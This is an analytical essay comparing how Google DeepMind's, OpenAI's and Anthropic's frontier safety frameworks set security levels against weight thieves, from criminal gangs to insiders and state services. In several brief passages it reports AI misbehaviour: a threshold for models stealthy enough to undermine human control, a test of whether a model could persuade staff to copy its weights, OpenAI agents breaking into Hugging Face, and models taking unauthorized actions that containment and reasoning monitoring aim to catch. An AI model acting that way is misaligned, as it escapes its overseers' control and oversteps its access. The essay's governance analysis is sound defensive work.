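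This addressed the main complaint about version 1.0, but Google recommended only SL2 for every threshold concerning weapons or cyberattacks. The first level above "status quo" on its old scale was roughly equivalent to RAND's level 3. Google had never assigned those thresholds a level, so it hadn't broken a promise. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) said it wanted to balance reducing risk against "fostering access and innovation", and that some of its own practices might exceed the recommendations.

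Version 3.0, from September 2025, kept the same levels and added a threshold for manipulation. It also dropped a separate threshold for automating attacks on poorly defended organisations. Version 3.1, from 17 April 2026, raised the level for all three kinds of misuse. The table shows both sets of recommendations. The last column combines Google's description of Security Level 2+ with RAND's definitions.

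| Critical Capability Level | What the model does | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 | Attackers the current level addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift 1 | Gives people with low to medium resources enough help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to add severe harm | 2 | 2+ | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts (OC2), plus insiders and well-resourced non-state groups |
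| Cyber uplift 1 | Gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to add severe harm | 2 | 2+ | The same |
| Harmful manipulation 1 (exploratory) | Systematically changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, enough to add severe harm | 2 | 2+ | The same |
| ML R&D acceleration 1 | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 | 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) |
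| ML R&D automation 1 | Can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 | 4 | Most standard operations by leading states (OC4) |

"ML R&D" stands for machine learning research and development. Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds for harm that is "significant" but not "severe". One covers weapons, and another covers models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation to undermine human control. Google recommends no particular security level for either.

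Google says the higher standard, Security Level 2+, is meant "to protect against non-state actors and insider threats". The change appears only in the framework itself. Google added a short passage on the tracked levels to its earlier announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* by Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), but the passage doesn't mention Security Level 2+.

Version 3.1 was still the newest version Google DeepMind listed at the end of July 2026. In September, the trade press article *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) still described that version's levels as Google's standard. In October, Google was assessing its newest model against the tracked levels.

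### What the plus adds

Google gives examples of what Security Level 2+ might add to RAND's SL2:

- dedicated teams that look for insider risks
- background checks and identity checks for staff with sensitive access
- reviews of training data for signs of tampering
- sandboxes, which isolate untrusted inputs while the system processes them
- simulated attacks that imitate well-resourced groups, including advanced persistent threats (APTs)
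- active searches for intruders, with people ready to respond around the clock

Some of these measures protect against tampering rather than theft. Reviewing the training data, for instance, guards against someone who wants to corrupt a model. In version 3.1, Google widened the purpose of its security measures to include stopping unauthorised changes to the weights.

The insider measures mostly involve vetting and monitoring people. Google says level 3 may add measures "designed to prevent unilateral access", along with tougher infrastructure and more protection against data being copied out. This suggests that one person acting alone might still be able to reach the weights at level 2+.

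If an engineer with a clean record and standing access decided to sell a model, a background check wouldn't catch her. The insider-risk team might notice her copying an unusual amount of data in time to stop her. At level 3, she would probably also need to deceive or recruit a colleague. Google could require a second person at level 2+ too, since the measures listed for both levels are only examples, but the framework doesn't commit it to doing so.

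Simulating APTs doesn't bring state attackers into scope either, because the outsiders Google adds at this level are explicitly "non-state". Practising against APTs should still improve Google's defences against everyone.

It is unclear how well level 2+ is supposed to work. Google's numbered levels follow RAND's goals, but RAND has no goal for 2+. Google says only that the extra measures are "designed to address risks" from these attackers, which could be true even if the measures stopped one insider in three.

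Some of the plus in level 2+ may also not be new. Google's section on deployment says that baseline controls "such as background checks and access restrictions" deal effectively with insider misuse, and that nothing further is necessary at this stage. Google probably means employees who misuse a model they are allowed to use, rather than employees who steal one. Even so, it counts background checks as part of the baseline there and as part of the plus in its description of level 2+.

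*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an assessment by a member of the research organisation GovAI writing in a personal capacity, calls the new level especially valuable now that more people recognise insiders as a serious risk to AI companies. That seems fair, because version 3.0 called for no protection against Google's own staff, beyond whatever SL2 happened to provide, for a model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon. The new level names those staff and, unlike Anthropic's 2025 amendment, doesn't exempt the ones with access to the weights.

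### Weapons: the people who gain most are poor thieves

Google gives only a short reason for each level. For weapons, it accepts that theft or a leak "could be highly damaging" but argues that the people who would gain most are unlikely to have the skill to steal the weights.

Google wrote this argument when the security level was lower. In version 2.0, the threshold covered "low-resourced" actors, who Google said were unlikely to pose much of a threat of theft. Version 3.0 widened the threshold to actors with "low to medium" resources, who are presumably somewhat more capable of theft, but left the level at 2. Version 3.1 raised the level to 2+ and kept the reason almost word for word.

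The published reason doesn't explain the plus. If the relevant attackers can't mount an OC3 attack, which roughly means one by insiders or well-resourced groups, then measures against such attacks aren't needed. Google may have decided that someone else could steal the model and pass it on, or that an insider with no money can be as dangerous as a well-resourced group. Either would be a good reason to raise the level, but Google doesn't give either one.

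The argument also depends on how Google defines the threshold. Version 1.0 had a second biological threshold, for models that help people with a PhD or more to develop new threats, but version 2.0 and later versions have no equivalent. A model that can help a government's weapons programme therefore falls under the same threshold as one that can only help an amateur, and gets the same recommendation of 2+. The claim that those who would gain most from a model can't steal it is plausible for the weaker model but not for the stronger one, because a state would gain a lot from the stronger model and is also capable of stealing it.

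### Cyberattacks: states may want it, but security costs too much

Google's argument about cyberattacks is different. It accepts that states might want such a model, but expects automated defence and social adaptation to limit the damage, so it concludes that higher security, "and the resulting costs to innovation, are likely not warranted".

This argument has some merit. A model that finds flaws in software can help the people who fix them, and Google would still have its copy after a theft. Google could give defenders early access and keep improving the model while the thief was left with an old version, but there is no equivalent remedy for a stolen pathogen recipe.

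But Google describes the adaptation as "a response to exfiltration", and people can only respond to a theft they know about. A state that stole a model for espionage would have good reason to keep the theft secret. Even if Google detected it, hospitals and water companies are often slow to install updates, and the thief could attack them in the meantime. Google doesn't estimate how quickly defenders would adapt or how much the extra security would slow innovation, so readers can't check the comparison.

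Google has become more explicit about states, but its conclusion has not changed. In version 2.0, it said such a model could help "fairly well-resourced threat actors" attack governments and critical infrastructure, and that the net harm from a theft was ambiguous. It did not name states as possible thieves until version 3.0.

For manipulation, Google argues that the harm would come relatively slowly and that society could defend itself. It doesn't discuss who would want to steal such a model or who would be able to. A government running a long propaganda campaign seems an obvious candidate to steal one, and slow harm is less reassuring if the thief can keep using the model for years. Google calls the manipulation threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

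### AI research: the likeliest thieves are well resourced

Google recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress. It fears that a thief could use the model to build more powerful ones, with lasting effects on society's ability to govern AI. It does not recommend a higher level because it expects the acceleration to come from models combined with a company's tools and working methods, so the weights alone would be less useful.

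That point is reasonable for a criminal gang, which would have no AI laboratory where it could use the model. A state or a large rival company could build its own tools, or might steal Google's, since software files are generally much smaller than the weights.

Google's reasoning about weapons implies that the security level should depend on whether the actors who would gain most from stolen weights are also good at stealing them. For AI that can accelerate AI research, they are, because using it that way takes a lot of computing power and skilled staff, which mostly belong to states and big companies. RAND didn't design SL3, the recommended level, to withstand a serious attempt by a state, so the recommendation leaves out many of the attackers most able to use what they steal.

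Google has also made this threshold vaguer and changed it so that models reach it later. In version 2.0, it covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate progress, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Since version 3.0, it has covered only a model that has already accelerated progress, and it no longer gives an example rate. Google sets alert thresholds to warn it when a model is getting close. But if it waits for the formal threshold, level 3 will apply only after Google has spent some time relying on a model valuable enough to accelerate the whole field.

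Google recommends SL4 for fully automated research, despite the harm to innovation, because a thief with enough computing power could quickly reach abilities far beyond the other thresholds. This "could be catastrophic" if nobody can defend against those abilities. This is the only recommendation in the table that covers states' targeted operations, and even SL4 isn't meant to stop their top-priority ones.

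### Recommendations to the whole field

Google describes each level as the minimum that "the field of frontier AI should apply", and says its own security may often be higher. Anthropic took a similar approach a year later, when it separated its own plans from its recommendations to the industry.

Google adds that the levels will be "of limited social utility" unless every frontier developer applies them. In its recommendation for SL4, it says that the field as a whole must adopt that level. It doesn't say what it will do if other companies don't adopt it.

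It may also lower a recommendation if a model isn't meaningfully more capable than others already available to the public. Version 2.0 allowed this only if the other models had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". In versions 3.0 and 3.1, it is enough that the other models have weaker security, so Google could relax its own security because a competitor had protected its model poorly.

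### How a model could pass below its level

Version 3.0 introduced an explicit rule for deciding when a model's risk is acceptable, and version 3.1 revised it. The example below applies the current rule to a hypothetical model.

Suppose that in 2027 Google has a model that has clearly accelerated its AI research. The recommended security level is 3, but in this example Google's security is at 2+, and a few researchers can still copy the weights without a second person's approval. Two competitors have similar models with security at about SL2.

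1. Google assesses the model and finds that it has reached ML R&D acceleration level 1. If it had reached no threshold, its risk would count as acceptable and the process would end here.
2. Google's staff put together a safety case, an argument that safeguards such as monitoring have made the model safe enough to use. Google's internal governance body accepts it. This step is necessary for outside release and for high-risk use within the company, but not for further development.
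3. Google checks the security of the weights, which is below level 3. But the rule offers an alternative. Google can "otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate", and one example it gives is security that matches or exceeds what other models with similar capabilities have.
4. Google's 2+ is better than its competitors' SL2, so the model passes.

Level 3 is meant to stop a criminal syndicate from stealing the weights, but nobody ever has to show that it would.

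If Google and both competitors used this rule and had SL2, each could point to the other two, and none would have to improve. If one competitor moved up to SL3, Google could still compare itself with the other, because the rule doesn't specify whether security has to match the best comparable model, the worst or the average. The comparison is also only an example, so Google could find its security adequate for some other reason even if both competitors had better protection.

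The argument for the alternative is that extra security achieves little if a thief can get an equally good model elsewhere. That may well be true, but the rule compares the companies' security, not what thieves can get. Companies also don't publish enough about their defences for Google to compare them reliably.

A third route is for Google to decide that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks. This makes sense for a model that Google actually intends to release, since anyone could then download the weights without stealing them.

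Version 3.1 is stricter than 3.0 in one way. In 3.0, Google introduced the conditions with "if, for example", which made them only illustrations. Google has since removed those words, so a model now has to meet the conditions in some form. But the security condition still contains examples, and Google has added another, "mitigations already in place". This makes the condition hard to fail, because Google can meet it by judging its existing security adequate.

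The "Security level 3" entry in the table doesn't guarantee that a model past the threshold has that level of security. Google's governance body could still insist on level 3 before approving the hypothetical model, and Google says other considerations may lead it to use stronger protections than the framework specifies.

Timing is another weak point. Google fully assesses a new model before its first outside release, but a thief can steal the weights as soon as they exist. Google says it applies some protections earlier, "where appropriate", and tests some versions during development. Still, a model that Google uses internally for months before that assessment could have less security than it turns out to need.

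### Who checks the decision

Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", so it matters who makes them. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google named three internal councils that might review its response when a model came close to a threshold. In version 3.1, it says it has a comprehensive governance structure with clearly defined responsibilities, but doesn't name any of the people or groups involved.

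The GovAI assessment of version 3.1 criticises this section as thin because readers can't tell who makes which decision, who can block a release, or what happens when people inside the company disagree. It also finds too little external accountability, because Google says it will involve outside experts "as needed" but doesn't specify when, how or with what information. Anthropic, by comparison, has committed to outside review of its Risk Reports under certain conditions.

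This criticism applies particularly to the security rule, because Google can accept a level below the recommended one if it considers that level adequate. The outcome then depends on whoever makes that judgement, whereas with a fixed level an outside auditor could at least ask whether Google had met it. Google tests its security infrastructure by having people try to break in, but it doesn't promise to publish the results or to tell the public when it accepts a lower level. It does aim to inform governments if a model past a threshold poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

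The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is much more pessimistic about AI risk than the companies, made a broader objection in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. It examined five developers' frameworks, including version 2.0 of Google's, and concluded that the companies had no adequate strategy for catastrophic risk and fell short of what mature fields expect from a risk assessment. Google has since partly answered this by adding the acceptance rule and describing its process in more detail. But the rule has no stated limit on how likely a theft or a catastrophe may be, so Google still decides what counts as acceptable.

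### Has a Gemini model reached these levels?

In October 2026, Google published a safety and security report on Gemini 4 Argon, its newest frontier model. In the summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" three thresholds: the Critical Capability Levels for cyberattacks and for weapons (specifically biological information), and the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. Google says it has put mitigations in place in response.

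In this statement, "unmitigated" means that Google is describing the model without its safeguards, which is roughly what a thief would have. "Approaching" is weaker than "reached", and under the acceptance rule Google considers security only when a model has reached a threshold. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, its policy required the stronger standard as soon as the company couldn't rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. Google's framework has no such rule. When a model sets off an alert, Google assesses how close it is to the threshold and draws up a response plan, which will usually but not necessarily include the recommended protections.

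The mitigations chapter of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers training, filters on the model's use, monitoring after release, the control of AI agents and a trusted access programme, according to the report's contents page. None of the chapter's headings is about protecting the weights from theft.

Mowshowitz approves of the report's length but found it frustrating, because he couldn't interpret many of the scores and the table of thresholds was confusing. He notes that Google, like its competitors, increasingly runs a lot of tests and then makes an overall judgement. He thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely in one that only wants to look safe. The decisions so far have seemed reasonable to him, but he writes that "no one is willing to commit to anything".

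If Argon or its successor reaches the cyber threshold, Google will recommend Security Level 2+. Google says states may want such a model, but that level doesn't require Google to be able to stop them from stealing it.

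## What does OpenAI require without naming attackers?

OpenAI promises to protect its most dangerous models against "external and internal adversaries" without saying who they are. Its policy lists security practices instead. Unlike Google, OpenAI cites no RAND level. It has no list of attackers like the one Anthropic withdrew, but it also doesn't exclude any attackers from its promise. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the policy.

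### From "relevant actors" to a list of practices

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated each model's danger as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, persuasion and the model's own autonomy. OpenAI based its security requirements on the model's rating before any safeguards were added, which is the right rating to use because a thief can remove the safeguards. Once a model rated "high", or OpenAI forecast that it would, the company had to harden its security against exfiltration. This might mean limiting access to the weights to a short list of named people, or running the model only in tightly controlled environments. OpenAI left its own security team to choose and assess the controls.

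The rule didn't name any attackers, but OpenAI gave two examples of how it would choose them. In one, a model rates "high" for persuasion, and OpenAI has to prevent exfiltration "by relevant actors", which would "likely include foreign disinformation groups". In the other, OpenAI forecasts that a model will become "critical" for cyberattacks within six months, and its security has to deal with "all newly relevant actors", though OpenAI never said who they would be. So the attackers in scope depended on who would want the model, and more came into scope as it grew more dangerous. Google reasons in a similar way.

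In 2023, OpenAI also considered the risk that a model might steal its own weights. It would have rated a model "critical" for autonomy if the model could get past the company's security and copy its weights out. One sample test checked whether a model could persuade employees to copy the weights somewhere else.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the worked examples and moved self-replication to a list of abilities for further study, which don't trigger a security standard by themselves. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent.

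In Appendix C.3, OpenAI lists the security practices it will require for High models:

- Threat modelling: work out how outsiders and insiders might get at a model or misuse it, and keep that picture up to date.
- Defence in depth: put several overlapping barriers in an attacker's way, from data-centre security to encryption.
- Access management: give staff only the access their jobs require, and make them log in with multi-factor authentication on managed devices.
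- Secure development: review code, vet suppliers, and have more than one person approve changes to critical infrastructure.
- Operational security: watch the logs around the clock, patch known flaws and run simulated attacks.
- Auditing: have outside auditors check the controls regularly, and publish a summary of the findings.

This is much more specific than the 2023 text, and an auditor could check most of it. But OpenAI says it "will require" these practices and yet introduces the whole appendix as illustrative, so it is unclear whether dropping one would breach the policy. Changes to critical infrastructure should have several people's approval, but access to a High model only "may require additional approvals", so an engineer with standing access might be able to reach the weights alone.

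OpenAI also aligns its practices with general standards such as ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Companies of every kind hold these certificates, so you can't tell from a certificate whether OpenAI could keep out an intelligence service.

OpenAI's High security standard is the same in all three areas, although different people would want to steal the models. With a High biology model, OpenAI is mainly concerned about terrorism by non-state actors using known pathogens or chemicals. A High self-improvement model would help every OpenAI researcher as much as a mid-career research engineer would, and rival laboratories and states probably have the most to gain from stealing it. Under its 2023 approach, OpenAI would have asked which actors were relevant to each model, but it now applies one list of security practices to both. That list is the only safeguard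 it requires for a High self-improvement model.

### When would a theft count as a failure?

If a foreign intelligence service bribed an OpenAI engineer and copied the weights of a High model, both the service and the engineer would be adversaries in the ordinary sense, and OpenAI's policy excludes neither. Read literally, the policy covers more attackers than Anthropic's list ever did.

However, OpenAI only says that its practices are "designed to protect against" these adversaries. If it had threat models, layered defences, restricted access and regular audits, a critic couldn't use the theft to show that it had broken its policy. This would be true even if the thief were an amateur working alone, whom any good security should stop.

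OpenAI probably has the information needed to judge this, because it's hard to write a useful threat model without assuming something about the attackers' skills and resources. It also prepares a Safeguards Report that matches each route to severe harm with controls, evidence of how well the controls work and an estimate of the remaining risk. The company's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the report and makes a recommendation. The leadership then decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

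So someone at OpenAI probably knows which attackers its security should stop, but outsiders can't tell, because the company doesn't promise to publish its threat models and reserves the right to redact or summarize what it discloses about safeguards.

OpenAI gives more detail about how it might test its protection against misuse. Its suggestions include measuring how many resources a tester needs to get past the model's refusals, how long the company takes to fix a known jailbreak, and how many accounts testers can open without detection. It says the method for security controls is similar but doesn't suggest any measures for them. It could easily adapt the first measure, for example by hiring testers with roughly the resources of RAND's OC3 attackers and reporting whether they reached the weights. One such test wouldn't prove much about the next attack, but it would show readers which attacker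 OpenAI had in mind.

### Critical models: stop until there is a standard

OpenAI requires security controls for a High model during development, but it requires safeguards against misuse only once it releases the model. A Critical model needs both during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

In version 2, OpenAI said its approach to Critical models would have to withstand malicious actors, "either internal or external", and misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions. It didn't write a Critical equivalent of Appendix C.3. Instead, in each of the three areas, it required itself to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

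AI Lab Watch, a project that monitors AI companies' safety practices, points out in its post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. The post also expresses moderate worry about the thresholds, especially the one for cyberattacks.

The missing standard, for Critical models, is the one most relevant to state attackers. A Critical model can help an expert create a highly dangerous new pathogen, break into many well-defended systems without human help, or fully automate AI research. Any government with a weapons programme or a hacking unit might want such a model. To set the standard, OpenAI would have had to decide whether its security should stop such a government, and in 2025 it put that decision off.

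### When a rival has weaker safeguards

OpenAI may also lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical model there without comparable safeguards. First, it must rigorously confirm the release and the lack of comparable safeguards, and judge that lowering its requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must then acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support its claim that it is more protective.

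These conditions are stricter than Google's, which let a company merely match a competitor's security without telling the public. They also make a race to the bottom harder, because two companies that each had to stay more protective than the other couldn't both use the clause at once.

But "more protective" is hard to judge without naming an attacker. Suppose the rival requires two people to approve access to its weights but rarely tests its defences, while OpenAI tests monthly but lets some engineers access its weights alone. Which company is more protective depends on whether the thief is an employee or an outsider.

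The clause makes most sense if the rival has published its weights, because a thief can then download a similar model and has less reason to steal OpenAI's. It makes less sense if the rival only runs its model as an online service with poor filters, because the rival can still fix the filters.

Other companies' models can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are good enough for a release, it considers the baseline risk from models that others have already deployed. OpenAI doesn't require a public announcement when this baseline risk changes the decision.

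### A second framework, for regulators

OpenAI (2026) published another policy on 28 May, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The company still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and says it may go beyond what the law requires.

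The Frontier Governance Framework has a lower bar for harm, covering risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It doesn't name attackers either, and its stated aim is to protect weights, training data and customer data from unauthorized access, disclosure or compromise. Its table of cyber capabilities describes some potential misusers, such as small organisations, but doesn't link its capability tiers to levels of security.

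The entries on weights are still more concrete than anything in Appendix C.3:

| Subject | What OpenAI says it does |
|---|---|
| Unreleased weights | Encrypts them in storage and in transit, monitors them continuously, logs access, and uses controls such as multi-factor login and approval by several people |
| Buildings that house the weights | Controls entry and carries out inspections |
| Access through an interface | Limits it to authorized staff, caps the rate of use, monitors it and regularly reviews who has it |
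| Insiders | Screens and trains employees and contractors, watches for unusual activity, runs models in sandboxes and restricts outbound data by default |
| Checks | Uses simulated attacks, vulnerability scans and outside audits |

OpenAI's listed controls on the weights now include approval by several people, which was only a possibility in 2025. OpenAI counts contractors as insiders and, unlike Anthropic in 2025, doesn't exempt insiders with access to the systems that run the model.

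OpenAI's entry on insiders doesn't distinguish an employee with a grudge from one working for a foreign government, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it expects its screening and monitoring to catch an employee working for a foreign government.

The EU code obliges developers to state a security goal, but OpenAI's may not appear in its public document. The company calls that document a "publicly available summary" of its Safety & Security Framework. This implies that a fuller version exists, which could name attackers without the public seeing it.

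### What OpenAI did about Astra's security

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had Critical cyber capabilities. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was tightening security for its more capable models, including through "enhanced model weight protections and encryption". It also paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the stricter requirements. OpenAI didn't describe the new weight protections or say which attackers they were meant to stop.

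Eleven days later it gave many more details in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but these were mostly about a different danger. In July, OpenAI's own agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, and it now described security measures as limits on "what AI systems can access or affect". The new requirements included:

- stronger isolation for any task that runs code written by a model
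- network controls that should still hold if an attacker takes over one task or service
- fewer shared services and standing privileges, with continuous simulated attacks on the barriers
- automated monitoring of a model's reasoning and actions, with alerts to staff within 30 minutes

OpenAI estimated that the monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the monitored activity. It applied its strictest security to work on Astra and on cyber models, and a significant number of those tasks remained on hold because they didn't meet the requirements.

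Some of these controls would also hinder a human thief. An outsider has fewer routes to a research cluster that OpenAI has isolated from the internet, and an employee with fewer standing privileges can do less damage. But OpenAI designed the controls to contain a model, so they don't necessarily stop a spy. For example, an engineer who can approve exceptions to the isolation could still steal the weights.

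On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into an attack that took control of the computer running it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes "two pathways" to severe cyber harm that its safeguards had to cover: malicious people using the model, and the model itself taking unauthorized actions.

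OpenAI doesn't treat theft of the weights as a separate pathway. It could count as malicious use, but OpenAI's protections against malicious use are mainly refusals, filters and monitoring, which wouldn't work after a theft. Astra refused more requests than GPT-5.6 Sol in jailbreak tests (91.5% compared with 59%), but that doesn't help once someone has the weights.

A thief would also get more than an ordinary customer does. OpenAI initially limited advanced cybersecurity work with Astra to a small group of testers. Tighter limits make weight security more important, because they increase what a criminal or a government gains by stealing the model instead of opening an account.

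The same applies to GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released to a few vetted customers on 5 November and also rated Critical. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the model helped OpenAI develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. OpenAI also reported more attempts at misuse, including by groups trying to "distill" its models, which means copying some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers and doesn't require access to the weights.

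### Did OpenAI update the framework first?

In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. It doesn't appear to have done so.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI publishes version 2 |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI says it can't rule out that Astra is Critical |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it will revise the framework |
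| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest training run, which it had put on hold |
| 1 September | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |
| 28 September | OpenAI says it is working on a framework for its new training safeguards |

In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the revision as a rewrite already in progress. When OpenAI designated Astra two weeks later, it linked to its April 2025 announcement of version 2 and used that version's definition of Critical. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, described the company as still working on a framework to codify its new practices. That framework may or may not be the same document as the rewrite. The rewrite doesn't seem to have been published as of mid-November, so outsiders can't tell whether it will name attackers.

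Missing the update wasn't a breach, because OpenAI had stated an expectation, not a commitment. The rule about halting development is more serious. The framework calls for a halt until OpenAI has specified the right safeguards, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had them. OpenAI did pause one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest run for longer, but some Astra training and testing continued.

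OpenAI has a reasonable defence. The halt applies only until OpenAI has specified controls that meet a Critical standard, and the rule doesn't require those controls to be public or part of the framework. By 7 August, OpenAI was already putting stricter controls in place and was still unsure whether Astra was Critical.

OpenAI has described many controls but has not published a Critical security standard to compare them with. An auditor can check a High model's controls against Appendix C.3, but for Astra, a more dangerous model, outsiders have only a series of posts about what the company was doing at the time.

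The second worked example in the 2023 framework describes almost this situation, with a model that is about to become critical for cyberattacks. OpenAI stops training until its safeguards are in place, asks for an outside audit, and secures the model against "all newly relevant actors". But its posts about Astra in August and early September 2026 didn't say which thieves had become newly relevant.

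### Should OpenAI say whom it plans to stop?

AI Lab Watch has asked OpenAI to say which actors it plans to withstand. OpenAI could do this in one sentence, such as "our High standard should stop criminal syndicates and any single employee, but not a major intelligence service". Auditors would then know what to test, and critics could argue about whether the goal was high enough and whether OpenAI met it, as Oliver Habryka did with Anthropic's goal.

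OpenAI explains only briefly why it might withhold information. It says it may redact what it publishes about its safeguards where necessary, "such as to protect intellectual property or safety". That is a good reason to withhold a detailed threat model, because a list of the weakest systems, the staff who can reach them and the attacks OpenAI expects would be very useful to a thief.

There is also a case for keeping even the general goal private. A company that admits it isn't trying to stop intelligence services may encourage them to attack. A public goal can also give false comfort, because nobody can be sure that security meant to stop a given attacker would work.

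These points are weaker than they look. A capable intelligence service would probably test OpenAI's defences whatever the policy said, and it would learn little from a stated aim of roughly RAND's SL3. Anthropic published its exemptions in much more detail, and Google still publishes its levels. A list of practices can also create false comfort, since readers may assume that so many controls would stop anyone.

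As a compromise, OpenAI could show the threat models to outside assessors, who could report whether the goal was reasonable and whether OpenAI met it. OpenAI took a step in this direction on 16 November 2026, when it signed agreements with four organisations, including METR, to carry out assessments from inside the company. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that the assessors can get access to unreleased models, source code and monitoring systems, though he thinks this falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. Their first assessments are about alignment and the safeguards on models during training and internal use. OpenAI hasn't said that any of the four will examine who could steal the weights.

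## How do the frameworks treat the same five attackers?

The three companies' frameworks are hard to compare as written, because Anthropic has withdrawn its list of attackers, Google cites a numbered security level, and OpenAI lists security practices. They are easier to compare by taking one model and checking how each framework treats the same five attackers.

The model in this comparison gives novices serious help with biological weapons. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers writing a policy, notes that the three companies behind Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think each decided, as a precaution, to act as though their model might have reached roughly this level.

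The thieves are:

- a ransomware gang that would sell whatever it took
- an espionage team working for a rival AI company
- an employee whose job gives him no access to the systems that process the weights
- an engineer who gets access to those systems for two weeks at a time
- a foreign intelligence service using a novel attack chain

The table is based on version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, version 3.1 of Google's and version 2 of OpenAI's, which OpenAI is rewriting. "Stated" means the company names a type of attacker that plainly includes the one in question. "Inferred" means the reader has to work out the answer from a broader phrase or an older document, and "silent" means nothing in the framework answers the question.

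| Attacker | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware gang | Inferred: in scope | Stated: in scope | Inferred: in scope |
| Rival's espionage team | Inferred: in scope | Stated: in scope | Inferred: in scope |
| Employee without access | Inferred: in scope | Stated: in scope | Stated: in scope |
| Engineer with temporary access | Inferred: out of scope | Stated: in scope | Stated: in scope |
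| State service with a novel attack chain | Inferred: out of scope | Inferred: out of scope | Silent |

The Anthropic column assumes that the company's ASL-3 protections are still meant to stop the attackers on its 2025 list. Anthropic built the protections for that purpose and promises to maintain them. Without this assumption, all five cells would be marked "silent".

OpenAI's column also needs careful reading because "external adversaries" could mean any outsider, from an amateur hacker to an intelligence service. It is reasonable to infer that practices such as fast patching and round-the-clock monitoring are meant to stop criminals and corporate spies, because most companies adopt them for that reason. There is no similar basis for judging whether they are also meant to stop an intelligence service.

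The frameworks agree on the gang, the rival and the employee without access, although only Google's is explicit about all three. They differ on the other two attackers.

### The engineer with two weeks' access

Google and OpenAI include insiders and make no exception for staff who can access the weights. Anthropic excluded those staff in May 2025, and its current policy does not bring them back into scope for this kind of model.

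But Anthropic has also described some of the most specific obstacles that such an engineer would face. ASL-3 came with two-person approvals that expire. In October 2024, Anthropic also said it planned to give researchers tools that don't touch the weights directly, and to plant fake model weights as traps for intruders. When it activated ASL-3 in May 2025, days after dropping sophisticated insiders from the attackers the standard must stop, Anthropic said it would keep improving its "mitigations against more sophisticated insider threats".

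Suppose the engineer decides to copy the weights during her two weeks. At Anthropic, a colleague has approved her access based on the reason she gave, but he may not see what she does next. The fake weights probably won't fool her, since she works with the real ones. The limit on outbound data is a bigger problem because it applies regardless of her level of access.

Google and OpenAI do cover her, but neither company's safety framework commits it to requiring a second person's approval for this model. OpenAI does list that control in its document for regulators.

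Anthropic's standard excludes this insider, but the company has also described how it would make her theft difficult. These positions are consistent because a scope statement defines what a company will answer for. If she stole the weights, Anthropic could say that its standard had never covered her, while Google would have to explain why measures meant for insiders had failed against one.

### The intelligence service

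Google and Anthropic both leave out the service, but in different ways. The measures that Google adds to RAND's SL2 cover only insiders and non-state outsiders. Anthropic used to exempt the service explicitly, and described the security measures in its report on activating ASL-3 as protecting the weights "against non-state threat actors". Its current policy no longer contains the exemption, but Anthropic doesn't recommend SL4 until a model can help to create new weapons.

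OpenAI has never excluded the service. The difference would matter most after a theft. If the service stole a similar model from each company, Google and Anthropic could say they hadn't promised to stop it. OpenAI couldn't say that, but it wouldn't clearly have broken its policy either, because it had promised only to follow a set of practices.

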